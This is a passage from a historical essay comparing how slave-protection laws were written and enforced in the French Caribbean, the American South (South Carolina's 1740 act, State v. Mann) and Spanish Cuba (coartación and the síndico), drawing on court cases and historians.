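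Still, the royal ordinance of 5 January 1840 filled the worst gap in the Code Noir. Prosecutors, who previously could wait for a complaint, now had to tour the estates and report on food, discipline, working hours, religious teaching and marriages.

The Ministère de la marine et des colonies' *Exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 5 janvier 1840*, an official summary of 1842, gives some results for Martinique. Between May and August 1841 three magistrates visited 170 estates in ten communes, and the colony's chief prosecutor visited 87 of these himself. They agreed that there was almost no religion on the estates. Most of the slaves who knew their prayers repeated them mechanically, and some of the old people taught the prayers to the children. A master who failed in his duties over religious instruction faced a fine of 25 to 100 francs, or twice that for a second offence.

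The planters at Le Carbet excused themselves from sending children to Sunday catechism by saying that Sunday belonged to the slaves and that they did not think they had the right to force them. The priest was supposed to teach on the estates from six to seven in the evening, but most slaves preferred to spend the hour resting or amusing themselves. After a cold reception from both masters and slaves, he decided to go only where he was invited, and he received almost no invitations.

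The slaves' refusal of religious instruction is understandable. The ministry wanted a special catechism for them, and had told its governors that the book should above all combat the prejudices that kept Black people from understanding "the necessity and the morality of work". After a day in the cane fields, an hour off was worth more to them than such a lesson. Officials had decided what the people under their protection needed without asking them, and then recorded their refusal as a lack of progress.

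Marriage followed much the same pattern. In six communes with more than three thousand slaves, the king's attorney at Fort-Royal found twelve lawful marriages. One of his explanations was that slaves had less reason than peasants to marry, because they did not need their children's labour and "the master's protection" kept them from want. His job included checking whether masters fed their slaves properly, and an inspector who already believed that masters kept them from want would probably not check very carefully. One planter, the mayor of his commune, encouraged weddings by paying for the party and by no longer whipping slaves who married. The magistrates reported this to his credit, though it suggests that he still whipped the unmarried ones.

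The ministry had trouble finding out what was happening even in its own programme. It could not publish the religious returns for most of 1841 because papers were missing for some Martinique parishes. Some of the money Parliament had meant for country chapels on the island went to repairing town churches that an earthquake had wrecked in 1839. Mackau admits that his department learned of this late. In August 1841 his predecessor passed on to the governors an accusation that colonial authorities were refusing to protect people who showed too much zeal, but said he had to believe it was unfounded. A few years later, critics of the colonial courts complained that promotions went to magistrates from planter families and that honest magistrates were losing heart.

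### When inspectors found something

Serious cases still had to go before a colonial court, where local landowners sat beside the judges as assessors and voted on guilt. In 1840 a court in Guadeloupe tried and acquitted the planter Douillard-Mahaudière, who had shut a woman called Lucile in a cell for twenty-two months because he suspected her of poisoning. A few years later a court in Martinique acquitted the Jaham brothers, two planters accused of extreme cruelty to their slaves. The abolitionist Victor Schoelcher published the details of such cases in Paris, where readers were appalled.

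The pattern closely resembles Lejeune's case, including the suspicion of poison. By the 1840s the state had more prosecutors, and some of them were willing to act, but a conviction still required the agreement of men who owned slaves. Parliament eventually responded in 1847 by removing the assessors from trials of free people accused of crimes against slaves, which left the verdict to professional magistrates. Slavery ended the next year, before it was clear whether this change would work.

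### The Mackau law

The law of 18 July 1845, usually called the Mackau law after the minister, was the last French attempt to improve slavery without ending it. It limited work to the hours between six in the morning and six in the evening, with two and a half hours of rest, though masters could demand more at harvest. It made ill-treatment punishable by prison as well as fines. An ordinance of 1846 then banned the whipping of women and cut the limit for men to fifteen strokes. The government loosened the rules on food, however, by letting slaves ask for a free day each week in place of the ration, a swap that Louis XIV's Code Noir had prohibited.

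The new part of the law concerned property. It reversed article 28 of the Code Noir by letting slaves own movable goods, save money and leave it to their heirs. It also let them buy their freedom, or that of a parent, spouse or child, with or without the master's consent. If master and slave could not agree on a price, a commission set it. Anyone freed this way had to work under contract for a free employer for the next five years.

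The right to buy one's freedom was a much bigger change than another limit on whipping, because a slave who could buy her way out did not need a magistrate to believe her. But she did need the money, and her master still controlled most of her time. Parliament set aside 400,000 francs to help. Slaves were usually valued at about 1,200 francs in these years, so paying the full price would have freed around 330 people. If France had spent the same sum every year, it would have needed some 750 years to free everyone, not counting births.

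Mackau had to report on the law to Parliament every year, an improvement on 1685, when no reports were required. The reports gave his opponents something to criticize. They complained that he had sent one to the upper house only the day before a debate on petitions against slavery, which left members no time to digest it.

### A dead letter, or a language

Most of the evidence suggests that the French protections went unenforced. Five prosecutions are known from more than sixty years in Saint-Domingue, and the best-documented of them ended in acquittal. Enforcement was no better in Louisiana, which had its own edict of 1724. *Why Judicial Testimony?*, an essay on Louisiana's court records, finds that the Superior Council generally took no interest in cases where masters had neglected, tortured or murdered slaves, although the law required it to investigate. Colin Dayan is among the harsher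 critics, arguing that slave law "offered protection and normalized abuse" at the same time, since a rule against mutilation makes an ordinary flogging look moderate.

Ghachem disagrees in *The Old Regime and the Haitian Revolution* (2012), though he recognizes how low the conviction rate was. According to a review essay, *Across Oceans and Revolutions* (2014), the book shows enslaved and free people continually negotiating over the limits of a master's sovereignty and who could be freed. On this reading, the Code Noir gave the crown a reason to intervene on plantations and gave slaves a language for requesting that intervention, which was still available when the old order collapsed.

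The fourteen people from Plaisance are good evidence for his view. Mathiasin quotes Régent's remark that slaves did not know about the clauses in their favour. That may be true of most places and most years, but in 1788 people on this estate knew that an official in Le Cap was supposed to listen to them, and they risked their lives to reach him.

Free people of colour, who wanted the same political rights as whites, cited the Code Noir's promise of equality for the freed, and they won those rights in 1792. When slaves in the north rose in 1791, a rumour spread that the king had granted them three free days a week and abolished the whip, and that the planters were hiding the decree. No such decree existed, but the rumour was plausible because the king had issued an ordinance on rest and whipping seven years earlier and the planters had fought it. In negotiations that winter, the rebel leaders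 asked for an end to the whip and for more free time, which at that stage amounted to a stronger version of the law the colonists had refused to obey.

In May 1793 the commissioners whom Paris had sent to save the colony reissued the old royal protections, had them translated into Creole, and ordered them read out on the plantations. This is the strongest evidence for Ghachem's view, because it shows a government turning to the Code Noir in an emergency and expecting slaves to care about it. It also shows how little the code could do by then. The commissioners were short of soldiers and the rebels had an army, and by the end of August one commissioner had declared everyone in the north free.

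The French jurist Jean Carbonnier, quoted in *Le Code Noir fait de l'esclave une chose*, made a more abstract version of the argument. He thought that the law's recognition of the slave as a human being would later destroy slavery. This overstates the effect of the law's wording, because French law had recognised slaves as human for more than a century before the revolt, and masters had lived with it comfortably.

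Ghachem's narrower claim is better supported. The rules did matter later, and they mattered most to people who could act if the other side broke them. The same rules covered Zabeth and Marie-Rose, and the governor was sympathetic, but the court let their killer go.

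## The American South: South Carolina's act of 1740 and State v. Mann

Planters on the American mainland sat in the assemblies that wrote their slave law, so owners had agreed to any limits it placed on them. The most influential of these laws was South Carolina's *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves* of 1740. It remained the basis of slavery there until 1865 and influenced codes throughout the South, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*.

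In September 1739, enslaved people near the Stono River seized guns and marched towards Spanish Florida, where runaways could get their freedom. According to *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*, about 20 white people and at least 100 enslaved people died, and slaves outnumbered whites two to one in the colony. Legislators had already been debating a new slave code for several months, and the revolt made them hurry, according to EBSCO's account of the act.

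The preamble justifies legal limits on an owner's power as a way to keep slaves obedient and to restrain owners from too much "rigour and cruelty". The first section then declares the colony's slaves and all their descendants to be "absolute slaves" and chattels personal.

### What the act controlled and what it limited

As in Barbados, most of the act is about control. Enslaved people needed a ticket to leave the plantation. Anyone who met more than seven enslaved men travelling together on a high road without a white person could give each of them up to twenty lashes. Justices of the peace could break up any meeting they thought dangerous. The Stono rebels had marched to drums, and under the act an owner who let slaves beat drums, blow horns or hold a feast with people from elsewhere forfeited £10.

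Section 45 forbade anyone to teach a slave to write or to employ one as a scribe. It mentions only writing, probably because a slave who could write could forge a ticket, although EBSCO's account includes reading in the ban. South Carolina banned teaching slaves to read in 1834.

The limits on owners come late in the act. The main penalties are below, along with two for helping slaves in ways the assembly prohibited. The sums are in South Carolina currency, which was then worth roughly an eighth as much as sterling.

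| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Wilfully murdering a slave | £700 and a lifelong ban from public office |
| Killing a slave in sudden passion or by "undue correction" | £350 |
| Cutting out a slave's tongue, putting out an eye, castrating, burning or dismembering | £100 |
| Teaching a slave to write | £100 |
| Giving slaves too little food or clothing | Up to £20 |
| Renting a slave a room | £20 |
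| Working slaves beyond the daily limit | £5 to £20 |
| Making a slave work on a Sunday | £5 for each slave |

The act set the same fine for castrating a slave as for teaching one to write. The fine for murdering a slave was higher, at three and a half times the most the public would pay an owner for an executed slave. A murderer who could not pay it had to serve seven years in a frontier garrison or at hard labour in the Charlestown workhouse. If the victim belonged to someone else, the owner received the murderer's pay.

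The section on cruelty lists the punishments that remained lawful: whipping or beating a person with a horsewhip, cowskin, switch or small stick; putting them in irons; and locking them up. The assembly set a limit of twenty lashes on many of the whippings that constables and strangers could give, but it set no limit for owners.

The act was vaguer than the Code Noir about provisions, requiring only that food, clothing and covering be "sufficient". It was much more exact about the best clothing slaves could wear. Section 40 names the cheap fabrics they were allowed, and a constable who saw a slave in anything better could take the garment and keep it.

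The act limited work to fifteen hours a day from late March to late September and fourteen for the rest of the year. With Sundays off, an owner could lawfully demand ninety hours a week in summer. Under the French law of 1845, the ordinary day was nine and a half hours, excluding breaks. In 1848 the South Carolina judge John Belton O'Neall reviewed the act for the state's planters in *The Negro Law of South Carolina*. He wrote that few masters now asked for more than twelve hours in summer or ten in winter. If he was right, the legal limit by then restrained only the very worst masters.

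### Complaint by somebody else

The Code Noir let slaves report neglect themselves, but under section 38 of the South Carolina act, "any person or persons, on behalf of such slave" could complain to the nearest justice of the peace. The justice summoned the owner, heard the case, and could order whatever relief he thought fit, as well as a fine.

Although the act does not expressly stop one slave from complaining for another, a slave's word was not evidence against a white owner. A complaint therefore needed a free neighbour, in practice a white one, who knew what went on in the owner's slave quarters and was willing to make an enemy of him. The neighbour received none of the fine, which went to the parish poor, whereas he would have kept the whole £20 for reporting a landlord who rented a slave a room.

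Even when someone complained, an owner could clear himself by swearing that he had not committed the neglect, unless there was positive proof that he had.

The same device appears in section 39, which deals with killing, maiming and unlawful beating. The legislators saw that plantations were far apart and that cruelty often happened with no white person there to give evidence. If a slave suffered this kind of harm and no white witness was present or willing to testify, the court was to presume that the owner or manager was guilty. But the accused could remove the presumption by his own oath, and the court then had to acquit him unless at least two witnesses clearly proved the offence. Since the presumption applied only when there were no willing white witnesses, there would hardly ever be two people to contradict him.

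Letting an accused man clear himself by his own oath was an extraordinary privilege. Under the ordinary common law of the time, a person on trial for a crime could not give sworn evidence, even to save his life. People took oaths seriously in 1740, and some guilty men may have refused to perjure themselves, but O'Neall called the rule "the greatest temptation ever presented to perjury" and wanted the legislature to remove it quickly. South Carolina had made the murder of a slave a capital crime in 1821, and by the time he wrote, its courts had allowed a man accused of that crime to clear himself by oath too.

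O'Neall also thought the food clause wise but the fine far too small. It had stayed at £20 in the old currency for over a century, which he valued at $13.66. He regretted that there was "great occasion" to enforce such a law in the state, and suggested that judges instruct every grand jury to look for owners who underfed their slaves. His criticism is useful evidence because he was defending slavery and wanted the law to be humane so that abolitionists would have less to complain about.

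A court decision provided a better incentive than the statute did. In *Fairchild v. Bell*, South Carolina judges held that if an owner abandoned a slave who needed food or medical care, anyone who supplied it could recover the cost from the owner. The court treated the owner as having agreed to pay, even though no such contract existed. A sick woman who was enslaved could not sue, but a doctor who treated her could sue for his bill. He therefore had a financial reason to go to court, which a neighbour complaining under the statute lacked.

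A woman held as a slave in South Carolina could claim in court that she was legally free, but only through a guardian, and the court presumed that she was a slave until the guardian proved otherwise. If she lost, the judges could have her whipped. Owners could free people until 1820, when the legislature reserved that power to itself.

### The bar on slave testimony

The rule that did most to protect cruel owners, in sections 13 and 14, barred slaves from testifying against whites. South Carolina courts could hear slaves, without an oath, as witnesses against other slaves and free Black people. The other slave states had much the same rule. By O'Neall's time, South Carolina also barred free Black people from testifying against whites, even though they could own land and bring lawsuits.

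French judges could at least use a slave's statement to guide an investigation. In the American South, slaves saw most of what an owner did, but their accounts could not help convict him, even if many of them agreed. The act required a white person to live on every plantation that had slaves, but this was often the overseer, who might have done the whipping himself.

The bar on slave testimony also makes the surviving cases unrepresentative. When a court did convict an owner, other white people had usually witnessed his cruelty. Battle's 1855 opinion in *State v. Robbins*, a North Carolina case, concerned a man indicted for murdering his slave Jim. The main witnesses were the man's three stepchildren, the eldest about seventeen, and there might have been no case if he had lived alone with his slaves.

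### Lydia and John Mann

*State v. Mann*, a case in the Supreme Court of North Carolina, concerned the shooting of an enslaved woman called Lydia. In 1829 she belonged to Elizabeth Jones, who had hired her out for a year to John Mann in Chowan County. Lydia committed a small offence, and Mann began to punish her. She ran off, and when she did not stop at his call, he shot and wounded her.

The state prosecuted Mann for battery. Judge Daniel told the jury that if the punishment was cruel and out of proportion to the offence, Mann was guilty, because he had only a "special property" in Lydia. On this view, a hirer bought a year of a slave's work but did not gain all the powers of an owner. The jury convicted him, and he appealed.

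Thomas Ruffin wrote the appeal opinion that overturned the conviction. He was one of the largest planters in Alamance County, according to NCpedia, North Carolina's online encyclopedia.

Ruffin dealt with the hirer first. The same court had decided in 1823 that a stranger who beat a slave committed a crime, partly because a slave whom anyone could attack was less useful to the master. Mann, however, had hired Lydia. He wanted her work, as an owner would, and Ruffin thought he needed the same powers to get it. In criminal law, the hirer was "for the time being, the owner". Jones could still sue Mann if he had permanently reduced Lydia's value, just as she could if he had ruined a horse she had lent him.

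That was enough to clear Mann, but Ruffin went on to ask whether an owner could commit a crime by beating his own slave. As far as he knew, nobody in North Carolina had ever prosecuted an owner for it. He took this custom as the best evidence of how much power the community thought a master needed.

The prosecution had compared masters to parents, teachers and the masters of apprentices, who could all use force but not excessive force. Ruffin rejected the comparison, and this is the most important step in his argument. He reasoned that a parent's authority exists for the good of the child, so a court can ask whether a beating served that purpose. But slavery, he argued, exists for the profit of the master, and slaves know this and cannot be persuaded that they have a moral duty to work for someone else's benefit. They will therefore obey only if the master has uncontrolled authority over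 their bodies. The master's power, Ruffin wrote, "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect".

He then argued that a court that began limiting this power would have nowhere to stop. If judges asked which of a master's powers were morally right, he wrote, the answer "will probably sweep away all of them". If they tried instead to fix the correct punishment for every act of disobedience, slaves would learn that they could appeal against their masters. He feared that slaves would then become more defiant and that masters would take revenge in private. He concluded that the courts should leave the subject alone unless the legislature passed a statute.

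Ruffin wrote that anyone thinking privately about this rule must reject it as a moral principle. He held that a judge had to apply it anyway, because slavery was the law and could not work without it.

### Weighing Ruffin's argument

Lejeune's defenders had made nearly the same argument in Saint-Domingue forty years earlier. Ruffin turned their reasoning into a rule of law and was more honest than most about what it implied.

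Ruffin's argument also has a gap, because he gave Mann, a hirer, the same immunity as an owner even though Mann lacked an owner's main reason for restraint. Ruffin reassured readers that slaves had other protection, above all the "private interest of the owner". An owner who crippled Lydia would lose years of her work and much of her price. Mann would lose only the rest of one year's work and perhaps a lawsuit, and Jones might not have been able to collect damages, since ANCHOR, a North Carolina history site, describes Mann as poor.

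Ruffin's claim that courts cannot limit an owner's force without undoing slavery is harder to assess. South Carolina had fined owners for maiming slaves since 1740, and its courts had extended the fine to any cruel beating, yet slavery there was as secure as anywhere. This would refute Ruffin if the limit was regularly enforced, but it may not have been, because an owner could clear himself by oath and his slaves could not testify. A fair test would need a slave society where slaves regularly took their owners to court and won.

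North Carolina soon found a way to restrain men like Mann without the criminal law. Judge Daniel, who had instructed the jury against Mann, was on the state's Supreme Court by 1843. That year, in *Copeland v. Parker*, he held that an overseer had no right to use a deadly weapon on a slave who was walking away against orders but not resisting. *Copeland* was a civil suit over what the overseer owed, so it could not lead to a criminal sentence.

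Federal judges have since cited *State v. Mann* as evidence that unrestrained violence was a necessary feature of American slavery, and Ruffin would probably have agreed.

### Owners whom the courts punished

Ten years after *Mann*, in *The State vs. John Hoover* (1839), Ruffin upheld a slave owner's death sentence. From December until the following March, Hoover tortured a woman he owned called Mira, who was in late pregnancy when the torture began and gave birth during those months. He beat her with clubs and iron chains, burned her, whipped her until the skin came off, underfed her, and sent her out to work in bad weather without enough clothes. A physician who examined her body found five wounds on her head, and other injuries that could have killed her on their own.

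Hoover told people who saw this that Mira had stolen turnips, tried to burn his barn or put poison in a pot. The only evidence was confessions he had whipped out of her, and he called no witnesses. The trial judge was generous to him, telling the jury that stealing turnips or disobeying an order counted as legal provocation, and that a killing in hot blood soon afterwards would be manslaughter. The jury still convicted him of murder.

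Ruffin wrote that provocation was irrelevant to cruelty that had lasted four months. He also rejected the instruction that the jury had to find intent to kill, because intent to do great bodily harm was enough. The court sent the case back for the sentence to be carried out.

In *Hoover*, Ruffin cited *Mann* with approval and kept its rule that no court could question how severely a master punished a slave. But he added that the master "must not kill." The court had already held in *State v. Reed* (1823) that the malicious killing of a slave was murder at common law, even without a statute. So under *Mann*, a court could not punish Mira's owner for the treatment witnesses had seen until she died.

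The same rule applied in the Virginia case of Simeon Souther, but the sentence was much lighter. On 1 September 1849, in Hanover County, Souther tied Sam, a man he owned, to a tree to punish him for getting drunk and trading with two men named Henry and Stone. He whipped Sam, beat him with a shingle, burned him, and had him washed in hot water steeped with red pepper. He made two other slaves help, and he kept saying that Sam was pretending to be hurt. The abuse, which included kicking and stamping, went on all day until Sam died.

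Souther had invited Henry and Stone to watch, and they became witnesses for the prosecution. The only other people who could have described the day were slaves. The jury found Souther guilty of second-degree murder and sentenced him to five years in prison, the minimum for the offence.

Souther still appealed, asking for a new trial on the ground that he had committed only manslaughter. Virginia's highest court had ruled in *Turner's Case*, in the 1820s, that an owner could not be indicted for beating his own slave, however malicious and excessive the beating. Souther's lawyers argued that the beating was therefore lawful, and that he had killed the man by accident in the course of a lawful act. Field, in *Souther v. Commonwealth* (1851), answered that the law protected masters from prosecution in order to keep slaves obedient, but did not make cruel beatings lawful. A master who inflicted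 them acted at his own peril, and if the slave died, it was murder.

The court thought Souther should have been convicted of first-degree murder, which carried the death penalty, because the statute expressly covered killing by excessive whipping. One judge disagreed, holding that first-degree murder required an intent to kill. The court refused Souther's request for a new trial, so his five-year sentence stood.

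### Why the courts drew the line at death

The judges could draw the line at death without deciding how much whipping was reasonable. This avoided Ruffin's objection to policing cruelty, that a court would have to set a scale of punishments and then hear appeals about it. Nor could anyone seriously argue that killing slaves was necessary to make them work.

The line was less sharp than it sounds. In *Hoover*, Ruffin added that if a slave died from a punishment "inflicted apparently with a good intent", the law would be lenient about whatever had carried the master too far. South Carolina's act of 1821 limited the penalty for an owner who killed a slave in sudden passion to a fine of up to $500 and up to six months in prison. A master who flogged a man to death in the usual way with an ordinary whip therefore had a fair chance of a light sentence, if anyone prosecuted him.

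The states differed below that line. South Carolina fined anyone, including the owner, £100 for maiming or cruelly beating a slave. In 1841 it also made beating a slave without sufficient provocation punishable by prison, but only if the slave was not in the offender's charge. Virginia and North Carolina did not punish an owner's non-fatal violence unless a particular statute forbade it.

A limit set at the victim's death is a poor way to prevent harm. Neighbours who saw Hoover beating Mira in January could not make him stop by threatening prosecution, because the law could punish him only once she was dead. And a man who thinks his victim is shamming, as Souther said he did, will not notice that the victim is close to death.

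### How often, and for whose benefit

According to Ruffin, North Carolina had not prosecuted any owners for ordinary cruelty to slaves up to 1829. There is no good rate for killings, because the printed reports mostly cover defendants who were convicted and appealed. They leave out most acquittals and an unknown number of deaths that no white person reported.

Historians have therefore argued mainly about what the laws were for. In *Homicide Justified*, Fede compares the law on killing slaves across the Atlantic world and stresses that it protected valuable property from hirers, overseers and poor whites who owned no slaves, though it also put some limits on masters. The economist Jenny Bourne Wahl puts more weight on public order in her work on Southern case law. In her view, courts restrained masters whose cruelty harmed other white people, for example when hungry slaves stole from the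 neighbours.

Mark Tushnet, who wrote a book on *Mann*, takes the judges' talk of humanity more seriously. He sees them as torn between slaves' humanity and owners' economic interests, and reads Ruffin as trying to resolve the conflict by leaving humane treatment to private feeling rather than law. Thomas Morris, in *Southern Slavery and the Law*, describes judges struggling to fit slavery into English common law while evangelical Christianity and the market pulled against it. He also warns that local practice often departed from doctrine, which is a good reason not to infer too much from a few appeals.

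O'Neall supports nearly all of them. In one paragraph he praises the acts of 1821 and 1841 for three reasons, all of which he seems to have believed: they shielded slaves who dared not defend themselves, taught men "wholly irresponsible in property" to leave other people's property alone, and made slaves work more willingly.

The property explanation fits the act of 1740 best, because the act compensated owners for injuries to their slaves. If a stranger beat a slave so badly that the slave could not work, the owner received fifteen shillings for each lost day and the cost of the cure, the parish poor got forty shillings, and the slave got nothing. The act did offer slaves twenty shillings for catching a runaway and five for carrying out a whipping on a constable's orders.

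But property interests cannot explain why Virginia imprisoned Souther for killing a slave he owned. Concern for public order might, and so might real disgust, which is clear in both appeal judgments. White Southerners also cared about how slavery looked to outsiders. In 1860 a Virginia court sentenced Charles Hudson to eighteen years for murdering Jane, a woman he owned. A local paper, in an article reproduced as Valley of the Shadow's *The Late Slave Murder Case*, said the verdict vindicated the Southern character against its enemies in the North.

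## Cuba: enslaved people who could bring claims

In *State v. Mann*, Thomas Ruffin predicted that slavery would stop working if slaves could appeal against their masters. Cuba is the nearest thing to a test of that prediction. Enslaved people there took their owners before judges and town officials from the late sixteenth century until slavery ended in 1886, and some won. An American who visited in the 1850s wrote that the island had "a master … above the masters".

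### The Siete Partidas

Spanish settlers brought with them the slave law of the *Siete Partidas* ("seven parts"), a code that Alfonso X of Castile had compiled in the thirteenth century. Its rules on slavery drew on Roman law. The code described slavery as contrary to nature and directed judges to favour freedom. A master controlled his slaves and whatever they acquired, but the law on murder did not distinguish between free and enslaved victims. Slaves could marry even if the master objected. A slave who was starved or tortured by a master could go to a judge, who could order a sale to someone else and give the old master the proceeds.

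This was gentler on owners than confiscation under the Code Noir, since a cruel master kept the money, but it gave the slave a way to leave him.

Cuban courts applied the code, and judges were still citing it in the mid-nineteenth century. In *Slave Law and Claims-Making in Cuba* (2004), Alejandro de la Fuente counted twenty-four appeals over slaves' freedom in Havana between 1668 and 1698. Owners brought fourteen of them, because the lower court had ruled for the slave. In 1693 an African man named Domingo Fernandez lost locally and appealed to the high court in Santo Domingo, on another island. Slaves could also testify, even in cases involving white people, which no South Carolina court would have allowed.

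### Buying freedom in instalments

The most useful right was *coartación*, which the *Partidas* do not explicitly state. By the 1590s, slaves and owners in Havana were agreeing on a fixed price for freedom, which the slave then paid in instalments. A person who had begun paying was called *coartado*. The custom existed long before it became a written rule, and some 250 years before French self-purchase under the Mackau law. Britain later regulated self-purchase in Trinidad, which it had taken from Spain.

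The first payment limited what the owner could do. A deed quoted in *An Institution for the Advancement of Slaves into Freedmen?* sets one woman's price at 350 pesos so that nobody could sell her for more. In 1690 a seventeen-year-old called Juan changed hands four times, always on condition that he would go free when he paid the remaining 200 pesos. The same year, when an owner sold a woman who had paid half her price, the contract transferred only half of her and entitled her to half of her own labour.

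In the 1850s the *Anti-Slavery Reporter*, a British abolitionist journal, printed the testimony of Maria Luisa Picard, which is detailed enough to follow one purchase from start to finish. She came from Lagos and was about eleven when a slave ship landed her near Havana. She worked as a nurse and cook, then as a house servant for a man named Valdez. The dollars in her account were equivalent to Cuban pesos.

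| Years after landing | What happened | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A broker bought her | No agreement |
| About 4 | Valdez bought her | No agreement |
| About 6 | She paid $250 and became coartada | $200 |
| About 12 | She left Valdez's household, free | Nothing |

Her full price was therefore $450, and she put down 56% of it. After that, Valdez could not sell her for more than $200. By the rule in the 1690 contract, she could also have claimed more than half of her working time, though lawyers were disputing that rule by the 1830s. She was otherwise still a slave, and Valdez could give her orders and punish her. Any child born before she finished paying would also have been a slave, at full price, because coartación covered only the mother. She needed about six more years to pay the last $200, or roughly $33 a year.

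Her husband, Manuel Vidau, made cigars. One owner had him flogged when he made fewer than 400 a day. The next let him find his own work, and he earned six or seven dollars a week and gave the owner four and a half. If he had saved everything he kept, he would have needed between four and a half and seven and a half years to save the $589 he eventually paid for his freedom. But he and thirty-nine others won a lottery, and his share was $400.

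Both accounts come from people who succeeded and could afford the passage to London. Coartación was open to people who could earn cash, and owners usually decided who was able to earn it. It also suited many owners, because a slave saving for freedom worked hard without an overseer and the owner ended up with most or all of the price of a replacement.

### The síndico

Slaves had only limited legal capacity, so by the late eighteenth century a town official called the *síndico procurador* spoke for them. He was a member of the town council whose usual job was to represent the public. *El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos* (Varella 2011) describes him hearing a slave's request in his office for a quarter of an hour or more, then negotiating with the owner or going to court. He acted more like the slave's own lawyer than the king's attorney did under the Code Noir,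 and could ask for a price, a new owner or a deed of freedom.

The síndico was unpaid and had many other duties, such as dealing with bread prices and street cleaning. In 1839 one síndico set the ticket prices for a travelling waxworks. When a síndico complained in 1837 about representing slaves without pay, the authorities let him charge a fee only if the owner had given cause for the slave's complaint, so he earned nothing from a claim that failed. Havana still had only one síndico in 1851, but it had four by 1865.

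Most síndicos were planters or merchants, and some owned many slaves. Richard Madden, a British official in Havana in the late 1830s, thought the office was a sham because the síndico was a planter and the accused owner was his neighbour. But José Serapio Mojarrieta, a lawyer who published a manual for síndicos in 1833, complained that they did too much for slaves, and said courts had fined some and suspended others for it. The colonial government evidently agreed with him in 1859, when it barred síndicos from defending slaves until 1865.

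Both complaints could be true of different men. It also helped that slaves could turn to officials other than the síndico. In Havana in the 1840s, these included the mayor, the political government, the intendant and the captain general, who governed the island. Varella finds that slaves went from one to another when the first refused them.

### Fifty pesos and a new owner

In 1842 the captain general, Jerónimo Valdés, put coartación into a written regulation. An owner could not refuse it to a slave who presented at least fifty pesos. If the owner and slave disagreed about the price, the owner chose one valuer, the síndico chose another for the slave, and a court named a third if the two valuers could not agree.

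The regulation also let coartados move to a new owner without the old owner's consent. If the slave had no good reason for leaving, the old owner could add the sales tax and the cost of the deed to the price. Previously, at least in principle, a slave had to show cruelty to force a sale. Varella argues that choosing an owner now gave slaves some control over their chances of freedom, since some owners let their slaves earn money and others did not. A thirteen-year-old coartada called Clemencia found herself a buyer when her owner died. The heirs objected and a judge claimed the case, but the síndico refused to give her up and the government backed him. Slave owners fought this right harder than most others, and they later succeeded in making their permission a condition for any change of owner.

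Valentina's case, which Varella reconstructs from the Havana archives, shows how an owner could obstruct the fifty-peso rule. She was twenty-four. Her third owner in about three years, a dentist named Miguel Vieta, rented her out and collected 17 pesos a month. She had cost 600 pesos in 1863. When she went to the síndico with fifty pesos, Vieta asked for 1,300. The valuers settled on 950, which left her 900 to pay.

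That price would have made her worse off than before, and she gave up the coartación. The amount an owner could take from a coartado's wages rose with the price, and at 900 pesos Vieta could claim 27 pesos a month. According to her side, the best-paid women day labourers earned about 18 pesos a month.

A second síndico, Juan Crespo, then found that Vieta had bribed both valuers, including the one meant to represent her, who was a clerk in the first síndico's office. The authorities annulled the agreement and ordered a new valuation, which came to 650 pesos. Valentina still thought this too high and sued. By then a doctor had certified that she had tuberculosis, which a doctor who worked for Vieta had denied. After two years of dispute, a judge valued her at the fifty pesos she had started with and ordered her freedom, but Vieta appealed.

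To become free, she had to prove that she was too ill to be worth much. Ten years later, a cook called Juana Criolla was in the same position. Her owner said she was thirty, but she said she was over fifty and called her price an impossibility. The fixed price protected people well once it was set, but an owner who could influence the valuation could make that protection useless.

### The instruction of 1789

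In May 1789, a few months after opening the slave trade to all his subjects, the king of Spain issued an instruction on the treatment of slaves throughout his American colonies. As written, its minimum welfare standards were the best designed of the slave era. García Rodríguez prints the text in *Voices of the Enslaved in Nineteenth-Century Cuba*.

The king set no ration, because climates and customs differed. Local officials and the síndico were to fix daily amounts of food and clothing by comparison with what free labourers commonly got, and to post them every month on the doors of town halls, churches and estate chapels. Slaves were to work from sunrise to sunset, with two hours a day to work for their own profit. An owner or steward could give at most twenty-five lashes, without causing serious bruising or bleeding.

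The section on enforcement dealt with most of the weaknesses of the French and American codes:

- Inspectors were to visit every estate three times a year.
- Priests who said mass on the estates could report abuse in confidence.
- Anyone could denounce an owner secretly and collect a third of the fine, which was 50 pesos for a first offence and 200 for a third.
- Owners had to give the town an annual list of their slaves and report any death within three days.
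- An owner who injured a slave badly faced the same criminal charges as for injuring a free person, and lost the slave. If the slave could no longer work, the owner paid for his keep for life.
- Officials had to account for any failure to enforce the rules when they left office.

The list of slaves was better than the registers Louis XVI had ordered in Saint-Domingue five years earlier, because the town kept it. But the instruction could have hurt slaves by making farm work their main occupation and taxing owners for keeping domestic servants. This would have pushed slaves out of the towns, where they could most easily earn money and find an official.

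Havana's sugar planters replied in January 1790. They told the king, "We in no way intend to contest these regulations," but then warned him that some of the regulations would cause very grave problems. The Texas A&M library's description of its *Collection of 16 Spanish documents concerning slavery in Cuba* lists their main objections. The planters said that slaves would see a limit on whipping as weakness and start to resist. They also said that work could not stop at sunset during the harvest, because cutting and processing the cane took twenty hours a day.

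Slave owners in Caracas and Santo Domingo protested too. The planters used the same argument that Nicolas Lejeune's defenders had used in Saint-Domingue two years before, but this time they kept officials from ever putting the law into effect. By Varella's account, the crown formally halted or repealed the instruction in 1804.

### The regulation of 1842

Valdés's 1842 regulation, which also contained the fifty-peso rule, revived some of this for Cuba. It required that field hands get two or three meals a day, with a daily minimum of six or eight plantains or the equivalent in roots, eight ounces of meat or salt cod, and four ounces of rice or other starch. If the meat was dried, this comes to roughly 2,300 to 2,800 kcal, a little more than the French ration of 1685 but still too little for a man doing heavy work. The regulation again limited lashes to twenty-five.

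The planters got the working hours they wanted. The ordinary working day was nine or ten hours, but at harvest on the sugar estates it was sixteen, with two hours for rest and six for sleep. Even South Carolina's act of 1740 had set a shorter maximum day. The Cuban harvest lasted for months, so for much of the year the rule barely limited how long enslaved people worked.

In late 1843 the authorities uncovered preparations for a revolt on estates around Matanzas, in the main sugar region. According to Tardieu (2003), in *De la represión del cimarronaje a la represión del tráfico negrero clandestino*, the regulation went unenforced as a result. Cubans remember 1844 as the year of the lash because officials had suspects whipped until they confessed, some of them to death. A government doing this was in no position to limit how many lashes planters gave.

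But Tardieu's verdict cannot apply to the whole text. Valentina relied on the fifty-peso rule some twenty years later, as did many others. The part of the regulation on coartación survived. It depended on a person with some money walking into an office, while the articles on food, hours and whipping depended on an official going out to an estate and confronting its owner.

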